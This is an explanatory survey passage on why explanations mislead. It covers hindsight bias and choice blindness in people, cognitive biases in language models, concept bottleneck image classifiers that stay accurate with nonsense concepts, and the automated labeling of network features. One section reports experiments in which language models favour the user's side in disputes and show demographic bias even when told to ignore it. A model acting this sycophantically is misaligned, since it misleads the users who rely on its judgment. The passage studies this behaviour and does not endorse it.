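People may also be better at setting an outcome aside than Fischhoff thought. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who answered with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.9%. When the researchers then asked the same people to answer with foresight, the average fell to 49.2%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Perhaps people who know the outcome often use it because they think the question calls for it. However, the average could be correct even if nobody recovered the judgment they would have made without knowing the outcome,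 since some people may have adjusted too much and others too little.

### Reasons people give for their own choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain even their own choices inaccurately. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

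Another experiment in the same paper suggests where such reasons come from. Students read a job applicant's file and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied some of the facts, such as whether she had been in a car accident or had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how much each fact affected the ratings. The students were mostly wrong about what had influenced their ratings, except for those of her intelligence. But their reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the file and were asked how such facts would affect a judgment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about what influences people. Geng and colleagues suspected much the same of their language models, whose lists of credit factors often matched the real ones no better than chance.

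Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people explain choices they had never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), 120 participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed at most 26% of these swaps. The rest of the time, they usually explained why they preferred the face in front of them. The researchers found little difference in detail, emotion or certainty between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

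This effect, called choice blindness, is a close human parallel to a proposer that has seen the decision. Some of the reasons participants gave could have come from their original choice or applied to both faces. But some participants praised a detail, such as earrings, that only the swapped-in face had. That detail cannot have been why they chose the other face, so they had found a reason to fit the face they were given.

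### Hindsight, anchoring and confirmation bias in language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of hindsight bias in language models. It tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for 30 biases. Each of its 30,000 tests consisted of two versions of a management decision that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. On hindsight bias, all 20 models scored between 0.12 and 0.53, with an average of 0.33, while random answers scored 0.01. In the most common form of the score, a model would get 0.33 if it answered 60% to one version and 40% to the other.

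Malberg and colleagues also found anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number or answer to pull later estimates toward it. For example, they asked a model whether it intended to spend more than 87% of a budget on some purpose, and then how much it would spend. The average anchoring score was 0.39. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 somewhat newer models for eight biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias but not hindsight. Depending on the model, 17.8% to 57.3% of responses were consistent with a bias. Results also varied a lot by bias, and Microsoft's phi-4 gave biased answers in 32% of the anchoring tests but only 1% of the confirmation bias tests.

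That 1% offers only limited reassurance. In Knipper and colleagues' example of a confirmation test, someone suspects flu, a doctor mentions that it might be strep throat, and the question is which medicine to ask for. Because the example states both possibilities, a model can easily avoid favoring the first. Confirmation bias may be more of a problem when a model has to come up with the considerations itself.

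*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* examines this situation in three small models. The researchers first had each model answer multiple-choice questions without any reasoning, and took the probabilities it gave to the answers as a measure of its beliefs. They then had it write out its reasoning. On commonsense questions, the more confident Mistral-7B had been at the start, the shorter its reasoning was. It also spent more of that reasoning on explaining the answer it reached and less on rejecting the alternatives. This resembles the leakage that Jethani and colleagues described, where an explanation leaves out the evidence against its conclusion. (Easy questions may simply need less reasoning, however, so the correlation doesn't prove that confidence distorted anything.)

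In a second, more telling experiment, the researchers gave Mistral-7B reasoning written by another small model, OLMo2-7B, and vice versa. The reasoning always supported a different answer from the one the model reading it had originally given. That model switched to the supported answer 57% to 83% of the time when its initial belief was weak, but only 38% to 51% of the time when the belief was strong, even though the reasoning contained enough information to settle the question.

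In those experiments, the model's belief came from its training. A proposer that explains a known decision instead gets the answer in its prompt, as the judges did in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). The judges were language models that saw a yes/no question and another model's answer, then predicted how that model would answer a related question. Hong and Roth use the term "anchoring" for a tendency to reuse the original answer. Seeing the other model's explanation usually reduced this tendency. When GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers, the share of predictions that repeated the original answer fell by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on the type of question and explanation. The share fell by 1 to 30 points where GPT-4's original answer had been wrong.

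These figures are changes, though, so they don't show how much the original answer misled the judges. A model often answers related questions the same way, so predicting that it will repeat its answer can be sensible. Measuring the harm would require comparing these judges with others that had not seen the answer. Hong and Roth also tested 28 human volunteers, with less encouraging results. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

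Information that should be irrelevant can still sway more recent models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, choose sets of story ingredients from a shared list and then rate such sets on a seven-point scale. Sets labeled as the judge's own selection scored about 4.9 on average, while those labeled as another language model's scored about 4.5. The true source made almost no difference. Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own sets, once the researchers accounted for the sets' quality and excluded two judges that gave most sets one of two neighboring scores.

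This concerns authorship and not knowledge of an outcome, but it is another reason not to let a proposer judge its own concepts.

### Disregarding a fact and never having it

If knowing the decision distorts an explanation, the simplest remedy would be to tell the proposer to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether language models can follow such an instruction. People cannot know for certain what they would have decided without a piece of information, but researchers can find this out for a language model by giving a fresh copy the same prompt with that information removed.

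Christian and Mazor used two models, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the larger GPT-4.1. They adapted 65 scenarios from a 2023 dataset on discrimination by Alex Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario calls for a yes/no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and "yes" always favors the person. Each came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a blind version that mentioned neither and used "they". They measured the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", in units called logits. A difference of 1.34 logits, for example, changes the odds by a factor of 3.8.

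The table shows how far the models' answers were from those of their blind copies, on average and regardless of direction.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, and an instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, and an instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, and a question about what it would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
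| The same, followed by a redacted version and an instruction to consider only that | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from the ones they gave without the information. The answers moved furthest when the models were asked what they would have decided without it, which is almost exactly what Fischhoff asked his students.

The instructions did reduce the average differences between groups, but both models still favored Black applicants under the first three. With the redacted version, no significant race or gender differences remained. The distances could grow even as these differences shrank, because a model that raises every applicant's chances by the same wrong amount treats the groups equally but still gets each decision wrong. The models could also overcorrect. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favored men by 0.67 logits, but when asked what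 it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender and race, it favored women by 1.95 logits.

The distances may exaggerate the failure somewhat. An instruction changes the wording of the question, which could shift a model's answers even if the scenario never mentioned race or gender. Adding the same instructions to the blind versions would show how much of the shift comes from the wording alone. Some large shifts also make no practical difference, since a model at 5 logits and a model at 10 will both almost certainly answer "yes". But other shifts do matter in practice, because the question about not knowing made the models much more likely to approve people whom their blind copies would have turned down.

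Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% of the time. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never used it. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender explicitly in these prompts, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of them, depending on the instruction. Qwen left them in 65% to 78%. Some prompts also omitted the question.

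The researchers therefore did the redaction themselves and gave each model its blind copy's answer. The models mostly adopted that answer. Their answers ended up closer to the blind ones than with no intervention, and the significant race and gender biases disappeared. This doesn't show that the models had learned to disregard the redacted information, because they were copying a good answer they had been given.

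In a further experiment, on sycophancy (the tendency to side with the user), the models did not always adopt the blind copy's answer. They read both sides of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up, with one side labeled as the user's. Switching that label changed support for the same position by 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Telling the models to disregard the user's identity helped Qwen little and GPT-4.1 only partly, while telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. Christian and Mazor then supplied the answer of a blind copy that knew the parties only by letters, such as "Person D". GPT-4.1 accepted this answer 83% of the time if it favored the user and 76% of the time if it did not. Qwen showed a similar gap, but its published figures are inconsistent, with acceptance rates of 94% for favorable answers, 89% for unfavorable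 ones and 85% overall.

Christian and Mazor interpret this as evidence that the models are sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic. That seems too strong, because the original prompt was still in the conversation and could have kept influencing the answer without the model representing its behavior as favoritism. Either way, a blind answer is less useful if an informed model makes the final decision.

### What carries over to choosing concepts

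Most of these experiments measure judgments about how likely an outcome is, how good something is, or whether to say yes. A proposer chooses which concepts an explanation can use, and a bias may be weaker or stronger in that task. Fischhoff's relevance ratings are the best evidence that knowing the result affects this choice, but his students rated facts that he had already selected. A direct test on language models would give the same 20 loan applications to three groups of proposers. One group would see the lender's real decisions, another would see the decisions reversed, and the third would see none. Comparing the concepts they propose would show how much their choices depend on the applications and how much on the decisions.

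A difference between the lists would not by itself show an error. Christian and Mazor could treat the blind answer as correct because race and gender should not affect those decisions. But a proposer is trying to explain the lender's refusals, so seeing them may also give it better ideas.

The failure of instructions probably does carry over, since it has less to do with race or gender than with the fact that everything in a language model's prompt can affect everything it writes afterward. Anyone who wants concepts unaffected by the decision should keep the decision out of the prompt, much as physicists and forensic examiners hide results from the people analyzing the data. They should also do the redaction themselves, because a model that leaves "he" in a supposedly gender-free prompt could also leave a collection notice in a loan file.

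But hiding the decision would not remove every source of bad explanations. In Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, people who had never read the applicant's file gave much the same wrong reasons as the students who had judged her. A proposer not shown the decision, but with the usual beliefs about lending, could likewise list income, age and venture purpose as concepts for explaining the 34-year-old's loan refusal, and miss the size of the loan.

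## Tests with meaningless concepts in image classifiers

Image classification is a good place to test concepts from a decision-blind proposer, because researchers there often have a language model write the concept vocabulary before the classifier makes any decisions. Several groups have also replaced the vocabulary with nonsense, and in some designs the classifier stayed about as accurate.

### From image to concept scores to class

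Most of this work uses concept bottleneck models, which classify an image in three steps. An image network first turns the image, say a photograph of a goldfish, into an embedding *z*, a list of *d* numbers. A concept layer then computes *k* concept scores, such as one for "orange fins" and one for "long flowing tail". In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, so the list of scores is *W*_c *z*, where *W*_c is a table of weights. A final layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a constant, *W*_F (*W*_c *z*) + *b*, and the model picks the class with the highest score.

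The model explains the answer "goldfish" by listing the concepts that contributed most to it. If "orange fins" has a score of 2 and a weight of 0.6 for goldfish, it contributes 1.2. The class depends on the image only through the concept scores, so the explanation ought to be faithful by design. A user who notices that the score for "orange fins" is wrong can also correct it and see whether the class changes.

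In the original concept bottleneck models, people labeled the concepts in every training image, which is expensive. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* instead takes its concepts from GPT-3's lists of attributes for each class and uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to measure how well a text matches an image, to label them. CLIP scores every attribute against every training image, and the concept layer learns to reproduce those scores. The final layer learns from the correct class labels, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

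GPT-3 is given all the possible answers but not the photograph, and it can't be given the decision because the classifier doesn't exist yet. After GPT-3 has proposed its concepts, a training algorithm fits the final layer, using the correct class of every training image to choose concepts from the vocabulary. This is a search for concepts that fit known answers, much like the search through 200 loan concepts, except that the training algorithm does the searching, not the model that proposed the concepts.

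### Replacing the vocabulary with nonsense

*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gave an early sign that the words may matter little. The researchers used CLIP without a bottleneck. CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with one sentence per class, such as "A photo of a waffle", and choosing the closest. Other researchers had improved on this by asking GPT-3 to describe each class and averaging the photograph's similarity to several sentences, such as one mentioning a waffle's round shape. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m".

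Averaged over eight datasets, CLIP's accuracy was 57.34% with plain class names, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. The 1.2-point gain from the descriptions had seemed to come from information about what each class looks like, but the random text produced about the same gain. With two other versions of CLIP, the descriptions beat the random text by 0.2 and 0.6 points. Every sentence still contained the class name, so CLIP could recognize a waffle from the word "waffle" whatever came after it. Averaging over many sentences probably also helped by reducing the effect of any single wording. The descriptions did help somewhat when added to random text and a broad category such as "food", raising average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%.

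A bottleneck model can classify images accurately with nonsense concepts, even though it has no class name to rely on. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tried two nonsense vocabularies: random strings such as "yeoxs", and words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "jurisprudentes". They used ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. A simple bottleneck model, as described above, reached more than 85% accuracy with either vocabulary. A classifier that used the embeddings directly, without any concepts, reached 91.3%.

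Such a model could give the photograph's high score on "yeoxs" as the reason for its classification, and this would accurately describe the arithmetic.

### Why nonsense works

The concept layer multiplies the embedding by *W*_c, and the final layer multiplies the resulting concept scores by *W*_F. Because both layers are linear, this is the same as multiplying the embedding by a single table of weights, *W*_F *W*_c. The model can therefore do anything that a classifier without concepts can do, provided the concept scores preserve enough of the embedding.

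For example, suppose the embedding has only two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, and a good score for "goldfish" is 3*z*₁ + *z*₂. Suppose also that the nonsense concept "yeoxs" computes *z*₁ + *z*₂ and another, "mdacdbud", computes *z*₁ − *z*₂. If the final layer gives "yeoxs" a weight of 2 and "mdacdbud" a weight of 1, the total is 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂) + (*z*₁ − *z*₂) = 3*z*₁ + *z*₂, which is the goldfish score. The final layer can recombine the two concepts this way because they measure different things about the embedding, even if neither string has anything to do with fish.

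Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how well this works when the concept layer is completely random. Each weight in *W*_c is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear classifier that reads the embedding directly and gives a class the score *f*(*z*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. Let *E*(*k*) be the average squared error of the best approximation to *f* that uses only *k* random concept scores. Then

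*E*(*k*) ≤ λ_max (1 − *k*/*d*) ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and *E*(*k*) = 0 if *k* ≥ *d*,

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights in *w*, and λ_max is the variance of the embeddings in the direction in which they vary most.

The proof is geometric. The *k* random concepts span *k* of the *d* dimensions of the embedding space, so on average they capture a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w* and miss the remaining 1 − *k*/*d*. The error is at most λ_max times the squared length of the part they miss. If there are *d* or more random concepts, they span the whole space with probability 1, and the error is zero.

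ResNet-18, a common image network, produces embeddings of 512 numbers. If the embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction and ‖*w*‖² is 4, the class score has a variance of 4. With 128 random concepts, the average squared error is at most 1 × (1 − 128/512) × 4 = 3. With 384 concepts it is at most 1. With 512 it is zero, and the random layer reproduces the original classifier exactly. Vocabularies of this size are normal. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* generated 892 concepts for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

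The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. It also concerns errors in class scores, and a model can pick the right class despite fairly large errors, so accuracy may be high long before *k* reaches *d*. A real concept layer isn't random, because it is trained to imitate CLIP, but the collapse doesn't depend on randomness. It only requires concept scores that cover the directions useful for telling the classes apart, and a large vocabulary usually covers them whatever its words mean.

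### Shuffled labels and informative decimals

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, kept the real concepts but gave each training image the concept labels of another image chosen at random, so a tractor might be marked as having whiskers. The labels kept their usual frequencies and combinations but carried no information about the picture. On CIFAR-100, the label-free model reached 65.3% with the shuffled labels and 64.8% with the correct ones.

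To run the test, Park had to turn off a filter that normally discards concepts the model has failed to learn, because it would have discarded all the meaningless ones. The standard procedure would therefore have caught these concepts, although its final accuracy would not have revealed a problem.

By contrast, a *hard* bottleneck model, which passes only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer, was 62.0% accurate with the correct labels and 1.0% accurate with shuffled ones, no better than guessing. The label-free model is *soft*, meaning it passes on decimal numbers, which can carry a lot of information unrelated to whether the concept is present.

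Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to recognize two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", but removed every four and five from the data. The right answer was therefore always no. They then trained a second network to predict whether a digit was odd or even from these two scores alone. It should have done no better than 50%, but it reached 69%. A digit that scores 0.02 for "is a four" looks slightly more like a four than one that scores 0.01, and this resemblance helps identify the digit.

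The network that scored the concepts had finished training before anyone introduced the odd-or-even task, so it could not have tailored its scores to the answers. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines leakage in a way that covers such cases. A concept leaks if its learned score has more mutual information with the class (reveals more about it) than the true concept does. The paper lists several causes, including concept scores that can hold too much information, too little training on the concepts themselves, and a vocabulary that lacks a concept the task requires. For example, a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts about a local biopsy may encode signs that the cancer has spread in its concept scores, because none of its concepts covers this.

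Parisini and colleagues hold that a hard model cannot leak if it learns its concepts separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal more about the data than expected, at least for simple images such as digits. This seems right, since 20 arbitrary yes/no questions can distinguish about a million cases. Park's 1.0% shows that a hard model can't exploit labels unrelated to the image, but one might still succeed with arbitrary concepts that do depend on the image.

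Park also tested the effect of correcting the concepts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, setting 50 of the 143 concepts to their reference values raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3%. The label-free model has no yes/no values to correct, so Park replaced each score with the average score of training images that had the same label, and accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%. This crude replacement erases the small differences between scores, so the drop suggests that the final layer had been relying on them.

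### Where the accuracy comes from in a bird dataset

Researchers most often test bottleneck models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species in which people have marked attributes such as bill shape and wing color. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately species can be identified from the 112 standard attributes alone. They trained several classifiers using only the human annotations for each photograph. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottleneck models is more than 70%.

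The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because only one person annotated each photograph, some of the annotations are wrong, and an image network may detect shades of color that a yes/no label leaves out. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and part of that explanation is how researchers prepare the data.

Most studies follow Koh and colleagues in giving every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, instead of using each photograph's own annotations. If most photographs of a species show a red wing, one in which the wing is hidden is also labeled as showing it. These labels agree with the individual annotations in only about 82% of cases. A model can therefore match every concept label by recognizing the species and looking up its attributes. The answer has helped to determine the concept labels, as it did with the marks for "unstable income" in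 the loan example.

Saralajew and colleagues then varied the design of a model trained on these species-level labels and measured how well its concept scores alone could identify the species. The amount of the image each score could depend on mattered most. With a network that took in the whole bird, the scores identified the species 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score had to come from a patch 33 pixels wide, to 32% with 17 pixels, and to 16% with 9 pixels. Some of this drop came from losing legitimate evidence, since concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 76.2%, and a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, which makes it a poor choice if the concepts are meant to explain the decision.

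Restricting scores to patches also showed where each score came from. The score peaked near the correct part 80% of the time for head concepts but only 18% of the time for body concepts. The model mostly based its scores for body, wing and tail concepts on the head, which is a good guide to the species, and the species determines the label. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

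Another test blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes. The model was a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. But blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone looking at the concept scores could have explained almost nothing about why.

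### Three remedies

Nonsense vocabularies work by combining many concepts, so Srivastava and colleagues propose allowing only a few. Their *number of effective concepts* is the average number of concepts that have a nonzero weight for a class:

NEC = (number of nonzero weights in *W*_F) / (number of classes).

They compared models at an NEC (number of effective concepts) of 5, which is few enough concepts for a person to read. The table gives the accuracy of a random concept layer, the label-free model, and their own model, which uses concepts grounded in image regions.

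| Images and image network | Random layer | Label-free | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, network trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| Birds, network trained on birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

With the limit, meaningful concepts outperform random ones in most rows. The label-free model's 35-point lead on ImageNet with CLIP is decent evidence that its concept layer has learned something useful. In the last row, however, the random layer beats the label-free model by 15 points. The image network used in that row had already learned to recognize these bird species, so a few random mixtures of its embedding may be enough to tell them apart.

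A limit of five concepts per class is also less restrictive than it sounds, because training can choose the five from the whole layer. The random layer for birds had 512 concepts, which allow about 288 billion sets of five, and training picks the set for each species with access to the correct answers.

Limiting the number of concepts a model uses does make its explanations reflect its decisions more accurately, though. People often display only the top five concepts of a model that uses many more. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each bird species, the label-free model changed 49.2% of its predictions. Their own model, trained under the limit, changed 0.12%.

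Srivastava and colleagues grounded concepts in image regions using Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws a box around whatever matches it in a picture. They asked a language model for the attributes of each class, ran the detector on the training images, and dropped every attribute that it never matched confidently. This removes concepts that can't be seen in a photograph, such as "loud music", which had made it into a label-free vocabulary. The concept layer then learns from the detector's yes/no detections and from crops of the boxed regions.

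The grounded model did best in every row, but its lead has more than one possible cause. For each training image, the detector looked only for the attributes listed for that image's correct class. If "orange fins" is listed for goldfish but not for clownfish, a clownfish is labeled as lacking orange fins even if it has them. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class that did not come from the image. Checking every attribute in every image would prevent this and show how much of the lead remains, but it would take much more computing.

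Tapli and colleagues instead tried to keep the two layers from collapsing into one by adding a step to the concept layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer is then no longer linear and can lose information that the concept scores don't need. With this change, using random strings as concepts lowers the model's accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, to roughly 60%.

That is an improvement on a test that showed no difference at all. But 60% accuracy is still very high for a vocabulary of random strings when guessing would get 1%, so Tapli and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the extra step forces predictions to pass genuinely through the concepts. Accuracy probably stays high because the concept layer learns to match scores from a model similar to CLIP, which compares its embedding of the image with its embedding of each string. The comparison is linear,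 so the similarities to 2,500 strings can preserve much of the information in the image embedding, just as a random layer would. Tapli and colleagues also train the final layer partly to match a classifier that uses the embeddings directly. This raises accuracy by about three points, and they acknowledge that it still needs to be checked for leakage.

They also offer a way to screen a vocabulary before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that match best, turn the match scores into proportions *p* that add up to 1, and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 match equally well. On ImageNet100, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. On the bird photographs, the attributes chosen by people scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The measure ranks the vocabularies correctly,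 but the gap between the bird attributes and Roman law is so small that it would be hard to set a cutoff.

### Concepts annotated by experts and by models

A good vocabulary is of little use if the model marks the concepts wrongly. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving every model the same vocabulary, taken from datasets that people had annotated, so the experiment cannot show who chooses better concepts. The model trained on expert annotations also learned its final layer differently from the label-free model and, on two of the three datasets, used a different image network, so the source of the annotations may not explain all of the differences in the results.

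CLIP's annotations were poor. On computer-drawn shapes, they had an average precision (the share of CLIP's marks that were correct) of 0.32 and recall (the share of true marks that CLIP found) of 0.30. On celebrity faces and birds, both averages were between 0.53 and 0.65. The table compares a model trained on expert annotations with the label-free model, which relies on CLIP. Class scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For all the scores, 1 is perfect.

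| Images | Class score, expert | Class score, label-free | Concept score, expert | Concept score, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn shapes | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Birds | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as the area under the ROC curve. Guessing would get 0.5 on that measure, and it's hard to see how a trained model could do so much worse. They may have rescaled the scores, so the comparisons between models are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

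Those comparisons are striking enough. The label-free model nearly matched the expert-trained one at naming birds and beat it on faces, with much less accurate concepts in both cases. The grounded model's concept score on birds was 0.79, far above the label-free model's 0.25, yet it was *worse* at naming the species, with 0.60 against 0.68. Somebody choosing between these two by class accuracy would pick the one with the worse concepts. (Grounding DINO's annotations of birds had a precision of 0.97, but this may flatter it if Debole and colleagues, like Srivastava and colleagues, only asked it about each species' own attributes.)

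The label-free and grounded models also did worse on birds than in the studies that introduced them, which used larger vocabularies. Debole and colleagues suspect that a larger vocabulary conveys more information about the class even if its concepts are meaningless, which the random-layer theorem also predicts.

### Accuracy is the wrong scorer

Researchers who report that a bottleneck model with generated concepts is 85% accurate are judging the vocabulary by class accuracy. Random strings give about the same accuracy in a linear model, so high accuracy does not validate a vocabulary. Better evidence is how much more accurate the model is than one with a random layer of the same size and the same limit on concepts. By that measure, generated vocabularies do well in some settings and badly in others.

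This problem arises because the models can predict the class from almost any set of scores, so it would remain even if the proposer had seen nothing. Random strings, which didn't depend on the class names, caused the same problem, as did scores for "is a four" from a network that had no information about odd and even numbers. These results therefore don't show that seeing the class names made GPT-3's concepts worse.

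An experiment to test whether it matters what the proposer sees would have to vary only that, keeping the classifier and the number of concepts fixed. One proposer could get unlabeled photographs, another the class names, and a third the photographs along with an existing classifier's decisions. With a linear bottleneck and a large vocabulary, all three would probably score equally well, so the experiment would also need a scoring method that gives random strings low scores.

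## Checking the labels that models give to internal features

Feature labeling starts with features found inside a trained network and looks for words to describe them, whereas a concept bottleneck starts with words and trains a network to match them. A sparse autoencoder for a single layer often has 16,000 features or more, so researchers leave most of the labeling to language models. A language model can easily find a label that fits the activations it has seen, but anyone with access to the network can just as easily test that label on new text.

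### From the strongest texts to a label

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI established the usual procedure in 2023, when they labeled about 300,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe its steps:

1. Run 50,000 texts through the target model and record how strongly the neuron activates, or "fires", on each token (a word or part of a word).
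2. Keep the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly.
3. Give GPT-4 these texts with their activations and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
4. Give the description to a scorer, also GPT-4, and measure how well it can predict the neuron's activations from the description alone.

Using the texts that activate a feature most strongly is practical because most features are inactive on most text, and 20 random texts might contain hardly any activations to describe. Bills and colleagues tried both and got better labels from the texts with the strongest activations.

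### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

The fourth step has several versions. Suppose the label is "French cities" and one test text is "We met in Lyon", where the feature's activation is 10 on "Lyon" and 0 on the other words.

In *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer guesses the feature's activation on every word. The score is the correlation between the guessed and real activations over all the test texts, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

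In *detection*, the scorer reads whole texts, such as "We met in Lyon" and "The soup was cold", and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. Guessing gets half of the answers right.

*Fuzzing* tests a label on individual words within a text. The scorer sees "We met in **Lyon**" or "We **met** in Lyon" and judges whether the feature fires on the marked word. A label such as "stories about travel" might score well in detection but would score badly in fuzzing, because it gives no reason to choose "Lyon" over "met".

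Detection and fuzzing are the standard scores in Delphi, a widely used labeling library from the research group EleutherAI.

### How "French cities" can pass

Suppose the feature fires on any capitalized word that comes after "in", at 10 if the word is a French city and at 8 for any other capitalized word. Among 50,000 texts, there are probably at least 20 with phrases like "in Lyon" or "in Marseille", and these will fill the top 20. A proposer that sees only those 20 will very likely answer "French cities", which fits all of them.

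| Text | If the label is "French cities" | If it is "capital letter after *in*" | What the feature does |
|---|---|---|---|
| We met in Lyon | Fires | Fires | Fires at 10 |
| Lyon has two rivers | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| We met in July | Silent | Fires | Fires at 8 |
| The soup was cold | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Only texts like "Lyon has two rivers" and "We met in July" can show which label is right, and the usual tests contain few of them. If one text in 1,000 mentions a French city without "in" before it, five random texts have a 0.5% chance of including one. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make the same calculation for a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled as firing on both 2000 and 2001. Half of what the label covers is wrong, but the label would still nearly always get a perfect simulation score,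 because Bills and colleagues scored each label on just five top-activating texts and five random ones.

Texts like "We met in July" are more common, and one could easily appear among the random texts in a simulation test. A scorer relying on the label "French cities" would then wrongly predict that the feature doesn't fire. The effect on the score is limited, since the correlation over "We met in Lyon" and "We met in July" is still 0.75. "We met in July" can't appear at all in a detection test that takes its positive examples from the top texts, because the feature fires too weakly on it for it to be a top text, but still fires, so it can't be a negative example.

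The procedure supplies mostly positive cases, accepts the first hypothesis that fits them and never requires testing it on a text that might refute it. The effect is much like confirmation bias, even if the proposer starts without a favorite hypothesis. *SAGE* (2025), which presents a labeling agent, similarly argues that explanations from single-pass labeling often lack empirical validation and that they miss features that respond to several distinct patterns.

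Vague wording can also make a label hard to refute. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the labels from Bills and colleagues. If a neuron labeled "mentions of pizza and related food items" doesn't activate on "lasagna", it's unclear whether the label is wrong.

### Two early audits

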